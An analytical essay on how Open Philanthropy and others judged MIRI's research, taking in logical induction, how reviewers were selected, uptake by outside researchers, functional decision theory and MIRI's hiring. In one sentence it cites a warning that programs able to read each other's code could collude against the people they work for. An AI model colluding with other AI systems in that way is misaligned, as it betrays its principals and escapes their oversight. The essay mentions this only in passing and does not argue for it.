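Garrabrant and colleagues show that every logical inductor is inductively coherent. They also consider the kind of example on which standard methods failed in *Asymptotic Convergence*, with statements in batches of 1, 10, 100 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of pi decides whether a whole batch is true. The price of each new statement correctly approaches 50 cents. But after a long batch of true statements, a record of 50% predictions looks badly calibrated, so the guarantee of calibration applies only when the frequency of true statements converges.

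The reviewers could have judged both papers correctly and still had little idea what the papers would lead to. Before the reviews, Soares had predicted that someone of the calibre of Scott Aaronson, a well-known complexity theorist, would probably get at least a little excited seeing the two together. This is weaker evidence of foresight than it looks, because Soares already knew that combining the papers had led to MIRI's result on logical induction. A funder looking at two other unimpressive papers would not know whether they would lead to anything.

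### What the theorem leaves unsolved

Nobody could use the algorithm in practice. Garrabrant and colleagues do not give a definite running time, which depends on the order in which the algorithm lists traders and tries out prices. They also prove that no program can calculate how long to wait before a theorem's price gets close to $1. If one could, a program could also decide whether each statement of arithmetic was provable, which is impossible. It would search for a proof while watching the price, and a price that was too low after the calculated wait would show that there was no proof.

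A logical inductor can also behave terribly for any finite period without violating the guarantees. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that someone could set every price to zero on the 23rd day, and the market would still be a logical inductor. One adviser objected to *Inductive Coherence* on the grounds that a long-run guarantee is little help in judging a system that has to act sooner, and the same objection applies to logical induction.

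There are other gaps:

- The algorithm can't concentrate on a question that someone needs answered. A user who wanted to know about Goldbach's conjecture would have to wait while it worked on everything else.
- It comes with no guarantee of sensible answers about impossible situations, such as what would follow if a proved theorem were false. Soares and Fallenstein had argued that an AI system needs such answers to compare its options, because a deterministic program will in fact choose only one of them.
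- It does not become certain of a general rule just because every example it has checked fits the rule. Earlier work had shown that no computable method can do this and also have some of the other properties on the list.

Garrabrant and colleagues compare the algorithm to Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction from the 1960s, which weighs every computable hypothesis by its simplicity. No computer can run Solomonoff's method, but machine learning researchers make good use of a similar idea when they combine the predictions of many models. Garrabrant and colleagues suggest trying a smaller market with simpler traders on a limited subject, but leave open whether this would work.

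### The 2017 review and grant

In 2016 Open Philanthropy said there was a strong chance it would renew its $500,000 grant to MIRI the next year, and that it would probably reassess MIRI in depth a year after that. Instead it renewed and increased its support early. In 2017 it recommended $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of MIRI's budget. According to MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project*, this was by far the largest contribution MIRI had received, and the grant depended on MIRI raising the other half elsewhere.

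Open Philanthropy gave two main reasons for the change. One was a very positive review of the work on logical induction by a machine learning researcher who met three criteria:

- The researcher was interested in AI safety.
- At least one of Open Philanthropy's close advisers rated the researcher as outstanding.
- The machine learning community generally regarded the researcher as outstanding.

Until then, Open Philanthropy had found nobody who met these criteria to a similar extent and was similarly excited about MIRI's technical research. The other reason was that it had made several more AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like a special endorsement.

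Three more years at the 2016 rate would have come to $1.5 million, so the two reasons together accounted for up to $2.25 million of the grant. Open Philanthropy did not say how much was due to each, but it did say that it would not generally offer a laboratory such a grant based on one review. It combined the review with its earlier reasons for supporting MIRI, including MIRI's thoughtfulness about AI risk, distinctive perspective and history of work on the subject.

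Open Philanthropy wrote that the balance of the advisers' opinions and arguments still left it sceptical of the value of MIRI's research. But it said the case that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" had become "much more robust". These positions are consistent, because someone who thinks a programme has a 15% chance of being extremely valuable expects it to fail but may still think it worth funding.

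The grant fits less well with what Open Philanthropy had said it would need to see. In 2016 it wrote that renewal after two years would probably require a stronger case for the relevance of MIRI's research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. Logical induction was an impressive result from the older agenda. The reviewer may have made a good case for its relevance, but Open Philanthropy's announcement does not include the reviewer's view on that.

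### What the theorem showed about ability and relevance

Logical induction was good evidence that MIRI's researchers could make technical progress. Philosophers and mathematicians had known about the problem for decades, and some had tried to weaken the Dutch book argument without getting a satisfactory result. The paper proved that one simple condition implies ten other properties, and luck is a poor explanation for such a proof. The result also makes it harder to sum up MIRI's output as the work of an unsupervised graduate student.

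The result was much weaker evidence that the problem mattered for AI safety. If the theorem raised the chance of progress in the earlier example from 50% to 95%, the chance that the programme was valuable would rise only from 10% to 19%, because the funder would still give a 20% chance that the problems matter.

The theorem did have some bearing on relevance. Some critics of HRAD think good reasoning is too messy for any precise theory to exist, and logical induction is a counterexample for at least one part of reasoning. Critics who think such a theory could exist but would take too much computation to apply have no reason to change their minds, because the algorithm is so slow.

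On self-reference, the result may even have strengthened an adviser's case against MIRI's research. The adviser who reviewed the paper on reflection thought that the paradoxes that affect logical systems would probably not affect a system that reasons with probabilities. Soares mostly agreed, and replied that MIRI was trying to turn such intuitions into mathematics and had recently had some success with logical induction. If probabilistic reasoners can trust themselves without paradox, then self-reference is less of an obstacle to safe AI than it seemed, and further research on it is less necessary. So solving a problem can show that a group is capable and also reduce the value of funding the group's further work.

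MIRI argued that the theory was relevant because researchers could use it as an ideal to compare practical systems with. Garrabrant and colleagues expected a reliable AI system to be easier to design if its shortcuts approximated an algorithm known to behave well in principle. They pointed out that some successful machine learning methods approximate ideal probabilistic reasoning in this way. This is plausible, but it was a prediction about systems that did not yet exist, and the advisers had already heard similar arguments. The advisers also learned nothing from the theorem about whether deep learning would soon lead to transformative AI, the case in which they expected MIRI's agenda to help least.

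Logical induction partly fits Yudkowsky's description of a useful safety technique as one with a very simple core. Its central idea, that fast traders should not be able to beat the market, takes one sentence to explain, but the proofs fill a long appendix. Yudkowsky also expected the complicated parts of a solution not to carry over to real AI systems, and in 2017 a funder could not tell whether even the simple part would.

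### One enthusiast among an unknown number of readers

The weight Open Philanthropy should have given the positive review depends on how it found the reviewer. As an invented example, suppose a qualified reader has a 30% chance of being enthusiastic if the work is valuable and a 10% chance if it is not. If a funder picks one reader in advance and that reader is enthusiastic, the likelihood ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.10 = 3.

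Now suppose that the funder asks ten readers and hears only that at least one was enthusiastic. If the readers judge independently, the probability of this is 1 − 0.7¹⁰ (about 97%) when the work is valuable and 1 − 0.9¹⁰ (about 65%) when it is not. The ratio falls to about 1.5, even though the enthusiastic review may be identical. The table shows the effect on a funder who initially gives the work a 10% chance of being valuable.

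| Readers asked | At least one enthusiast if valuable | At least one enthusiast if not | Likelihood ratio | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% | 3.0 | 25% |
| 3 | 66% | 27% | 2.4 | 21% |
| 5 | 83% | 41% | 2.0 | 18% |
| 10 | 97% | 65% | 1.5 | 14% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 88% | 1.1 | 11% |

A funder who required a 20% chance of success would make the grant after asking three readers but not after asking five.

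The evidence is worse still if the funder knows that the other nine readers saw the same work and were unenthusiastic. The ratio is then 3 × (0.7 ÷ 0.9)⁹, or about 0.31, which lowers the estimate from 10% to about 3%. With these figures, five unenthusiastic readers are enough to outweigh one enthusiast.

The number of people Open Philanthropy approached is not known. It had evidently looked for others, since it wrote that it "previously could find no one" who was comparably qualified and excited about MIRI's technical research in general. But people who had been unimpressed by MIRI's earlier papers had not necessarily read the better one on logical induction, so they should not all count as readers who rejected it. If the reviewer was one of the first outside experts to read the new work, the right ratio could be close to 3. Open Philanthropy had already allowed for its advisers' doubts in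 2016, and should have counted them again only if the advisers had studied the new result and remained unconvinced.

The three criteria were good reasons to give this reader's opinion more weight than most. An outstanding machine learning researcher could judge whether the mathematics was deep, and someone interested in AI safety was more likely to see its purpose. The external reviewers of 2016 had usually lacked that interest. Open Philanthropy could not have asked very many people, because so few met all three criteria. This limits how much selection could have weakened the evidence.

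Selection also matters less if enthusiasm is rare. Suppose such a researcher would be enthusiastic only 6% of the time if the work were valuable and 2% of the time if it were not. The ratio for one reader is still 3, but the ratio for at least one enthusiastic reader among ten is about 2.5 instead of 1.5. Enthusiasm for MIRI's theory was probably rare among leading machine learning researchers, because the theory was so far from their own work.

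But the reviewer's interest in AI safety may have made them less independent, since MIRI had done much to spread that interest. Gregory Lewis had a similar worry about the early excitement over the paper. Commenting on a 2016 MIRI fundraising post, he noted that the people blogging about the result were former MIRI staff or already in its sphere of influence. He added that an earlier MIRI "blockbuster result", in decision theory, had so far been a disappointment. Open Philanthropy did not say whether its reviewer had any connection with MIRI, or whether it chose the three criteria before learning the reviewer's opinion.

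A funder could remove most of this uncertainty with little effort. Before sending out a paper, it could write down which readers it planned to ask and what it would conclude from each possible set of answers. It could then publish the number of readers and the number who were enthusiastic, without naming anyone.

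## Judging by whether other researchers take up the work

Uptake can reveal a more considered judgement than a review, because someone who builds on a paper has decided to spend months on it instead of on something else, while a reviewer reads it because a funder has asked for an opinion. In 2017 Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy argued that MIRI's work on highly reliable agent design (HRAD) had too little uptake.

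### Dewey's argument from few advocates

Dewey thought the best case for HRAD was as basic science, which had a good record of clearing up confusion, as with Maxwell on electromagnetism or Turing on computation. His argument then went as follows:

1. If HRAD were good basic science of AI, a reasonable number of AI researchers outside MIRI would recognise this, even if the style was foreign to them.
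2. If HRAD applied to systems like those of 2017, AI researchers would find it much more interesting.
3. HRAD had few strong advocates among AI researchers, even among those Dewey considered very thoughtful about the risks.
4. HRAD was therefore less likely to be good basic science, and less likely to apply to systems like those of 2017.

Dewey also doubted that early advanced AI systems would fit HRAD's formal descriptions. Given these concerns, he thought there was about a 20% chance that mature HRAD research would significantly help people build aligned AI if they did little other alignment research. He halved this to a final estimate of 10% because he thought another approach, training systems to reason as people do, would probably leave HRAD little to add. He could not say how many advocates it would take to change his mind, since that would depend on who they were and why they were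 interested.

MIRI was outside academia and didn't write like academics, so researchers might have ignored its work even if it was good. Dewey accepted that this explained some of the neglect, but gave three reasons to think it did not explain all of it.

The 2016 reviewers generally described the papers' questions and conclusions accurately, and some were impressed by the paper on reflection. Dewey would have expected cruder and more dismissive reviews from people reacting to MIRI's manner. He also knew Open Philanthropy's technical advisers well and was confident that their doubts came from technical knowledge and research taste. He called their assessment probably the most important evidence he had on this point.

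His third reason was that academics had taken up other MIRI topics. Researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell leads at Berkeley, were publishing on value specification (how to give a system the right goals) and corrigibility (how to make a system accept correction). *The Off-Switch Game*, for example, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues at Berkeley, showed that a robot unsure what its owner wants can have a reason to let the owner switch it off. If academics could take up these topics from MIRI, its odd position and style had not put them off all its work.

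This comparison is useful because it holds the institution fixed, but the topics also differed in how well they suited academics. Researchers could study value specification with existing methods for learning goals from behaviour, while a machine learning student had no such methods for studying logical uncertainty. Open Philanthropy had also given the Berkeley centre about $5.5 million in 2016, so it had partly paid for the interest that Dewey was citing.

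Open Philanthropy had already used the advisers' assessment to judge MIRI's research in 2016, so it was not new evidence in 2017. Without it, Dewey's argument rests on the lack of response from researchers who had mostly not read the work. A machine learning researcher who replied to Dewey said that the AI community's response was not very informative because people were not aware of MIRI's research.

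### The decision theory counterexample

Dewey himself raised the best objection to his argument. MIRI also worked on decision theory, the study of what makes a choice rational. Under its functional decision theory, an agent should choose as if it were settling the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure runs.

Causal and functional decision theory differ on how two copies of a program should play a prisoner's dilemma. Each copy does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each copy should defect under causal decision theory, which considers only what an act causes, but cooperate under functional decision theory, because identical programs will make the same choice.

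Dewey was "pretty sure" that this work was a very significant step forward for philosophical decision theory, yet it had won far fewer advocates among philosophers than he would have expected. He kept his high opinion of it and blamed social dynamics and poor communication for the neglect. He excused the decision theory's neglect but not HRAD's because he had separate evidence that the decision theory was good. That evidence was mostly conversations with a very small number of philosophers who had seriously evaluated it, plus the absence of good objections and, to a small extent, his own reading.

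Dewey reasonably treated the two cases differently. He reported that people who had studied the decision theory closely thought well of it, while most of the advisers who had studied HRAD closely did not. But in both cases he was relying on the opinions of informed readers, and the number of advocates had little influence on his verdict.

The decision theory case should also have made him less confident that having few advocates was evidence of poor work. If academics had ignored one important MIRI theory for social reasons, they were more likely to be ignoring others. As a rough illustration, if poor work from MIRI lacked advocates 95% of the time and good work 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio would be 0.42, and a lack of advocates would cut a 25% chance that the work is good to 12%. If the decision theory case raised the figure for good work to 60%, the ratio would be 0.63 and the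 chance would fall only to 17%.

All of this assumes that the decision theory was as good as Dewey believed, but he had little evidence for that. The absence of good objections is weak evidence of quality if few philosophers have read the work. Dewey took experts' silence about MIRI as a sign that they had no strong objection, although Karnofsky had once drawn the opposite conclusion from it.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz wrote in 2018 that he had refereed the main paper on functional decision theory for a philosophy journal. He had recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after an earlier round of changes. In 2020 the *Journal of Philosophy*, one of the discipline's leading journals, published a defence of the theory by the philosopher Ben Levinstein and MIRI's Nate Soares. Even so, Rice and Manheim reported in 2022 that academic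 decision theorists were still mostly comparing causal decision theory with its older rival, evidential decision theory.

A central objection to functional decision theory is that it asks what would happen if a deterministic program gave a different output, when such a program can give only one output in a given situation. Nobody has worked out how to define these "logical counterfactuals" in general. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) call them the theory's most problematic element in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a mostly Google-based study of agents that predict one another. They get the same cooperation between similar agents without using logical counterfactuals. Their agent is uncertain which program it is running, so it can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do.

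A leading research group has taken functional decision theory's aim seriously but rejected its method. If philosophers neglected the theory partly because its method was undefined, poor communication was not the only reason. The theory would then be a weaker counterexample to Dewey's argument against HRAD, and that argument would be somewhat stronger than he thought.

### What has happened to logical induction since 2016

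Logical induction was HRAD's most impressive result, so it is the best test of whether the agenda could attract outsiders. It also quickly gained one strong advocate, Open Philanthropy's 2017 reviewer.

MIRI said at the end of 2016 that it was submitting the full version of "Logical Induction" to journals. Garrabrant and colleagues revised the paper until December 2020, but its arXiv entry lists no journal. A short version appeared in 2017 in the proceedings of a conference on rationality and knowledge. The lack of a journal article is weak evidence about quality, since MIRI did not want to recreate academia's pressure to publish, but it made the work easier for academics to miss.

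Counting citations would give equal weight to a one-line mention of a theorem, made to show familiarity with the field, and a year's work extending it. One-line mentions are more common in the later literature.

Some of the mentions are admiring. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024), which designs markets for claims that nobody can ever settle, calls logical induction "the crown jewel of the logical uncertainty literature", but treats it as work on a related problem and says that neither problem includes the other.

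In *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey meant to recruit other mathematicians, Lionel Levine similarly describes logical induction as one way for an AI agent to estimate whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before the agent can prove the answer. This suggestion for how someone might use the theory comes ten years after the theorem.

Garrabrant and colleagues had acknowledged that their algorithm does not make decisions. The closest thing to an extension is *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023), which offers a theory of decisions for agents that cannot work out every logical fact. Roughly, such an agent must keep testing every hypothesis that a fast program can express, and must follow the ones that yield the rewards they predict. This resembles the rule that no fast trader may beat the market. The three researchers also prove a result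 about which strategies such agents can settle into when they interact. Oesterheld and Conitzer were at Carnegie Mellon University, but Demski was at MIRI, so only part of this counts as uptake by outsiders.

Andrew Critch, who co-wrote the original paper, also co-wrote *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), an agenda for research on AI risk. *ARCHES* credits logical induction with many desirable properties, but notes that the theory sets no upper limit on what a reasoner with limited computing power can do and gives no useful estimate of how much computing a task will take. Someone trying to predict the behaviour of a real AI system would need both.

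### A paper that might have used it

*At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) addresses nearly the same problem as logical induction but does not cite it. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a theory of evidence whose language is rich enough for science and whose probabilities people can work out. Mercier et al. take this to mean that the language must include arithmetic and that a computer must be able to calculate the probabilities.

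No program can calculate probabilities for all statements of arithmetic if those probabilities must respect logic. Suppose a function gives every theorem of arithmetic a probability of 1 and, when arithmetic proves two statements incompatible, gives "one or the other is true" the sum of their probabilities. A program that could calculate this function could settle every statement of arithmetic consistently, one after another, by always choosing an answer that keeps the probability of all its answers together above zero. Gödel's incompleteness theorem rules this out. At best, a program can approach such a function in the limit, but nobody can tell how close it has come.

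They end by saying that they still don't know how to define a computable probability function that learns logically. They suggest looking for a middle ground between knowing every theorem and ignoring logic altogether.

Logical induction is an obvious candidate for that middle ground. A program can calculate each day's prices, which break some of the laws of probability, and the prices approach a limit of the kind that the impossibility proof allows. Mercier and colleagues might well reject it, because they consider a function that is computable only in the limit useless without some guarantee about how fast the errors shrink, and logical induction has no good one. But one would expect a paper on this question to discuss the result, if only to explain why it falls short. Its absence fits Rice and Manheim's observation that no academic discipline had embraced HRAD or fully evaluated it.

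### The MIRI results that outsiders did use

Researchers have taken up two other lines of MIRI research more substantially. One is reflective oracles, the subject of the grain-of-truth paper that Open Philanthropy left out of its 2016 review. A reflective oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the device. It answers at random when any definite answer would make itself false.

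Meulemans and colleagues adapt reflective oracles, which they call "a landmark mathematical construction", because their agents face an infinite regress in which each predicts what the other predicts about it. They use the adapted idea to build idealised agents whose possible models of the world include the true one, with the other agents in it. None of the 13 authors worked at MIRI. Their long reference list includes several MIRI papers but not *Logical Induction*.

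However, at least one of the 13 already had ties to the work. Marcus Hutter created the theory of ideal agents that reflective oracles were meant to extend, and had written several papers with Jan Leike, who co-wrote the grain of truth paper. The resulting theory is also far from practical use. No computer can run the agents, and they can predict one another only if they all consult the same oracle.

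The other line concerns programs that read each other's code. In 2014 a group that included Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Christiano studied FairBot, a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. This follows from a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, who proved that if a system of arithmetic can prove "if φ is provable, then φ", it can also prove φ. Here φ is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If φ is provable, both programs will find a proof and cooperate, which makes φ true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove φ.

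Critch later adapted the argument to programs that search only for proofs up to a fixed length. His version assumed that a system can confirm a proof in a number of steps proportional to the proof's length. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) replaces this assumption with a theorem that gives a weaker limit, and shows that the weaker limit is enough. Researchers rarely do this much work on a result they cite only out of politeness. Levine reports that another group has used a computer to check proofs of this kind of cooperation. Levine also lists as an open problem how long the proof search must be before two copies of FairBot cooperate.

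A funder who had looked only at logical induction would therefore have underestimated how much other researchers used MIRI's theory. But both of these lines of work were used by people who study how several agents reason about each other. MIRI had mainly argued that its theory would help someone design a single reliable AI system, and this uptake does little to support that claim. The uptake may even point to a danger, since Levine warns that programs able to read each other's code could also collude against the people they work for.

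### Why popularity and quality come apart

Researchers choose topics partly by what their colleagues, employers and students want. In 2017 those people mostly wanted deep learning. A theory of idealised reasoners would have attracted few of them whether or not it was sound, so its lack of advocates is weaker evidence against it. Fashion can also lead a funder to overrate work, because a mediocre paper on a popular method may gain hundreds of citations as the field grows.

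Tractable problems have a similar advantage. A doctoral student needs results within a few years, so a problem that known methods can solve will draw more people than a more important one that they can't. This may be partly why work on value specification spread faster than work on logical uncertainty. Tractability matters to funders too, but it isn't evidence that a solution would reduce the risk from AI.

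In a small field, uptake can also be less independent than it looks. A simple count would include the agenda Critch co-wrote and the paper Demski co-wrote as two works that took up logical induction. Excluding works by anyone connected to MIRI would be too strict, since it would leave out many of the people who understand the theory. It makes more sense to give such works less weight and look at what they do with the theory. Critch's agenda is more informative than most because it criticises a theory he helped to create.

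Neglect can even be a reason to fund something. Dewey pointed out that other researchers and funders were unlikely to do HRAD work if MIRI did not, so a funder's money would make more difference if the work turned out to matter. As an illustration, say a popular approach has a 20% chance of being valuable, but others would do 90% of the work anyway. An unpopular approach has a 10% chance, and others would do only 20% of it. If the value of each grows in proportion to the work done, the funder's share of the expected value is:

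popular approach: 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%
unpopular approach: 0.10 × 0.80 = 8%

Dewey thought MIRI was about the right size to keep producing evidence and to give other AI researchers a chance to come across HRAD and become advocates. He did not conclude that MIRI should grow, because he expected most of the benefit of Open Philanthropy's safety grants at the time to come from increasing the number of experts in the field, and unpopular research was worse at doing that.

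### Papers that wait years for readers

Some good work stays obscure for a long time. Ke, Ferrara and colleagues measured this for 22 million papers published over more than a century in *Defining and identifying Sleeping Beauties in science* (2015). For each paper, they drew a straight line from its citations in the year of publication to its citations in its most-cited year. They added up how far the paper fell below the line each year, dividing each gap by that year's citations if there were more than one.

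A paper with 0, 0, 0, 1 and 8 citations in its first five years falls short of a straight line from its first count to its peak by 0, 2, 4, 5 and 0, and scores 11. A paper whose citations rise steadily scores zero. Ke and colleagues found no clear break between ordinary papers and extreme cases, and concluded that late recognition is not exceptional. One of the highest scores went to a 1935 paper on quantum mechanics by Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen, whose citations did not rise sharply until the 1990s. Many papers recognized late became important outside the discipline in which they first appeared, which could also happen to a theory that falls between logic, philosophy and AI.

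Unusual work is especially likely to be taken up late. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against novelty in science*, looked at research articles from 2001 and counted a paper as novel if its references combined journals that no earlier paper had combined. About 11% did. The most novel papers were less likely than others to be among the most cited in the first few years, but more likely to be among the top 1% after about 15 years. Their citations also varied more, so novelty raised the chance of both failure and great success.

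These studies are a reason not to judge research by its early citations, but they don't show that a neglected paper is probably good. Ke and colleagues' best-known cases are papers that somebody eventually found useful, and most unread papers stay unread. Citations also measure influence, which is only a proxy for being right or useful.

The studies suggest that a lack of uptake should count more heavily against a theory as time passes. Suppose that 30% of valuable theories of this kind find outside users within three years and 70% within ten, compared with 10% and 15% of worthless ones. Having no outside users after three years then has a likelihood ratio of 0.70 ÷ 0.90, or 0.78, which lowers a 20% chance that the theory is valuable to 16%. After ten years the ratio is 0.30 ÷ 0.85, or 0.35, which lowers the same 20% chance to 8%.

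Dewey was writing less than three years after MIRI published its agenda and less than one year after *Logical Induction*. Even if his other reasons were good, he was counting the lack of advocates when it was still very weak evidence. By 2026 it would have been stronger evidence, but by then outsiders were using reflective oracles and the work on cooperating programs. They mostly admired logical induction without building on it.

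## Judging by whom the work recruits

Someone who joins the group behind a theory may spend years on it, compared with perhaps a few months for someone who only builds on it. Funders can also follow hiring easily, because organisations announce it. Funders and grantees have claimed that recruits are good for the field of AI safety and that they show the research is good, often making both claims together.

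### Why a useful recruit may be weak evidence

In 2016 Open Philanthropy expected a grant to MIRI to increase the number of technical researchers who thought carefully about AI safety. It did not expect MIRI to draw many of them away from places where they might do more good, such as the top AI laboratories. In 2017 Daniel Dewey said that he thought HRAD was less useful than other safety work for building the field, and that a line of research has to be among the most promising available to do this well. So a funder needs some idea of whether the research is good before it can count the recruits as a benefit.

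When a recruit's choice is stronger evidence that the research is good, the field may gain less from it. Someone who turned down a safety job at a leading laboratory to join MIRI would have compared the two and preferred MIRI's research, but by Open Philanthropy's reasoning the move might have been a loss for AI safety. The recruits Open Philanthropy hoped for did not give up such a job, so their choice revealed little about how MIRI's research compared with the alternatives.

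In 2011 the Singularity Institute pointed to a different kind of recruit, a friend of the community whom Google had hired. According to Karnofsky's notes, the friend had joined Google's team for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as broadly capable as a person, and another friend might soon follow. This suggests that the institute's friends were able people. But Google wanted them for its own project, and nobody had given up a job at Google to work on the institute's theory.

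### What a career choice can reveal

Suppose a mathematician with several good offers spends months reading a group's papers, questions the authors and then joins them. A mistake could waste years of the mathematician's career. People who change careers to make AI safer also have to ask whether the research will do that, and this is the question about relevance that funders find hardest.

Few real recruits match this description. In *Upcoming AMA with new MIRI Executive Director Nate Soares*, Soares recalls attending a first MIRI workshop in December 2013, while working at Google, and getting a job offer soon afterwards. Leaving Google was a real sacrifice, but the decision to join MIRI could not have been based on a judgment of its technical agenda, because the agenda had not yet been written and Soares went on to co-write it.

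MIRI's *2016 in Review* (2017) reports that the research team grew from three people to six in 2015. Patrick LaVictoire, Jessica Taylor, Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant joined, and Soares moved to running the organisation. At the time, a funder could have inferred little more than that MIRI could attract mathematicians. Garrabrant arrived in December and within a year had led the work on logical induction. That work was far better evidence than the hiring, and it fits Open Philanthropy's decision to ask for papers by newer staff.

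Growth then slowed, although MIRI (2016) had said that Open Philanthropy's grant would help it double the team again. By March 2017 it had seven research fellows and assistant fellows. It had left a post for a type theorist unfilled, and a $75,000 project with Stuart Russell had fallen through because a postdoctoral position at Berkeley wasn't filled in time. That project was on corrigibility, which academics had taken up more readily than HRAD, so an unfilled position is poor evidence that researchers have a low opinion of a topic.

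The 2017 hires were more informative. MIRI recruited Sam Eisenstat and Marcello Herreshoff from Google. It also hired Abram Demski, a co-author of *Inductive Coherence*, and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of *Logical Induction*. Demski and Benson-Tilsen knew the research about as well as anyone outside MIRI could, but as co-authors they had already decided that it was worth their time. A funder who had already counted them among the theory's supporters learned little more when they joined.

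Other researchers left in the same year. MIRI had started a second agenda in 2016, on making machine learning systems safe, and Open Philanthropy had given this as a reason to think MIRI's research might improve. MIRI's *2017 in Review* (2018) reports that the researchers working on that agenda had moved on to other projects on good terms, and that MIRI had found the agenda less obviously tractable than its others. The review does not say where they went, but MIRI's *May 2017 Newsletter* (2017) mentions that Ryan Carey, hired the previous September to help with the agenda, had taken a second affiliation with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

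MIRI (2017) acknowledged in a footnote to its fundraising post that its staff had grown less than it had budgeted for because of turnover. A funder could probably learn more from the departures than from the new hires, because the people who left had tried the research.

### Hiring for research that recruits could not read

In December 2017 MIRI set a goal of hiring about ten more research staff within two years, mostly software engineers, for new lines of work that relied more on programming. It had already decided to keep much of this work private. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) described the general aims, such as finding new foundations for AI that would be easier to understand than today's machine learning, but left out the technical details. It admitted that this privacy would make it harder to attract and evaluate researchers.

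The hiring went well anyway:

| Date | Research team | What MIRI aimed for or expected |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2015 | 6 | About 10 in total |
| March 2017 | 7 | 10 within three to four months |
| December 2017 | About 11 | About 10 more in two years |
| December 2019 | 19, and another starting in February | About 10 more by the end of 2021 |

The figure for December 2017 comes from taking a later headcount and subtracting the eight people MIRI said it had added, and MIRI may not have counted its staff the same way each time. MIRI also forecast its hiring fairly well. In *2018 in Review* (2019), it predicted six to eight additions by the end of 2019, and it added eight.

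Many of the new staff had strong records. MIRI hired Buck Shlegeris, the first employee of the recruiting company Triplebyte, and Ben Weinstein-Raun, who had worked on self-driving cars at Cruise. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) introduced James Payor, who had studied at MIT and won a silver medal at the International Olympiad in Informatics. Jeremy Schlatter had worked at Google and OpenAI, and Evan Hubinger had interned at OpenAI. Others were just starting out, such as Seraphina Nix, who was about to graduate from Oberlin College.

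None of the recruits could have read the unpublished results before applying. Some may have seen parts of the work as interns or during a trial, but most must have had other reasons for wanting to join.

The cause was probably the main reason people joined MIRI. MIRI told applicants that the work might improve humanity's chances of survival, and that their colleagues would share that concern. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity Comparison*, a guide for donors, says that people not motivated by AI safety would be unlikely to produce work like MIRI's. Someone who had already settled on AI safety had few other places to work. MIRI listed only three other dedicated technical teams, at Berkeley, OpenAI and DeepMind. Since MIRI did not require a doctorate, a background in machine learning or any research experience, some of its recruits may have had no offer from the other three.

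Money also made hiring easier. In 2011 MIRI paid some fellows $1,500 a month plus room and board, and gave others only room and board. By the end of 2017, it was generally willing to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed. In 2018 it raised the wages it offered interns, and said this let it recruit people, especially engineers, who had other opportunities. Better pay is a sensible way to hire good staff, but when engineers give up less to join, their joining is weaker evidence that they have confidence in the research. The hiring was also partly a result of the funder's own support, because Open Philanthropy's grant had paid for some of MIRI's growth.

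A funder may learn little about the research from a famous recruit. Edward Kmett, the best-known recruit, was a leading developer of software for the programming language Haskell. MIRI (2018) announced that Jaan Tallinn, a long-standing donor, had provided the initial funding for Kmett's post, and that Kmett would continue research he had begun independently on a language for writing complex programs with known properties. MIRI did not consider this part of its core research. Hubinger also planned to work outside the core research, on a problem within amplification, an approach to alignment that Paul Christiano had proposed. Both hires reflected well on MIRI as a place to work, but neither was an endorsement of its main research programme.

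### How recruits came to agree with MIRI

MIRI found most of its new staff through workshops it ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that teaches reasoning skills. Programmers spent four and a half days, at MIRI's expense, learning about the risks of AI, practising techniques for clearer thinking and hearing about the work of MIRI and other safety groups. MIRI ran eight of these workshops in 2018. One participant joined full-time that year, four became interns, and about ten more had good prospects of joining within a year.

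How much MIRI's hires tell a funder depends on how many people MIRI asked, as with the enthusiastic reviewer of 2017. If one programmer in 50 would find MIRI's outlook compelling whether or not its research was sound, MIRI could hire ten people by inviting 500. A funder would learn more from the share of well-informed people who accepted an offer, but MIRI published neither the number who attended nor the number who turned down an offer.

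MIRI openly acknowledged that many people find its outlook strange at first and are won over only after months or years of "MIRI's worldview slowly rubbing off on them". It raised the possibility that they had been misled by "false-but-compelling ideas". It also warned that anyone who wasn't excited by logical induction or functional decision theory probably wouldn't like the new work either. Gradual persuasion does not show that the ideas are wrong, since people often need time to understand an unfamiliar subject. But it would produce committed recruits whether the ideas were right or wrong, and MIRI was choosing from people who already shared its taste.

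MIRI's reputation in the effective altruism community may have drawn many of these recruits, and a funder had already counted that reputation as evidence. Nick Tarleton, one of the engineers hired in 2017, had attended MIRI's first summer fellows programme, and Rafe Kennedy came from a hostel for people in the effective altruism community.

In late 2019, then, a funder could have inferred that MIRI was good at persuading capable programmers to work on AI risk, but not that its research was going well. The post that announced the growing team also quoted Soares, who reported steady progress but was disappointed at how long it was taking to get exciting results. A year later, MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) quoted him as saying that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed".

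### What informed recruits do after two years

A funder would learn more by checking on recruits two years after they joined. By then they will have seen the research from the inside, including anything the group keeps private, and any initial enthusiasm from a good workshop will have faded. The funder could list everyone who joined in a given year, including those who have left, and count how many still choose to work on the same research, at that organisation or elsewhere. It could also ask each of them in confidence why they stayed or left, and whether the results matched their expectations.

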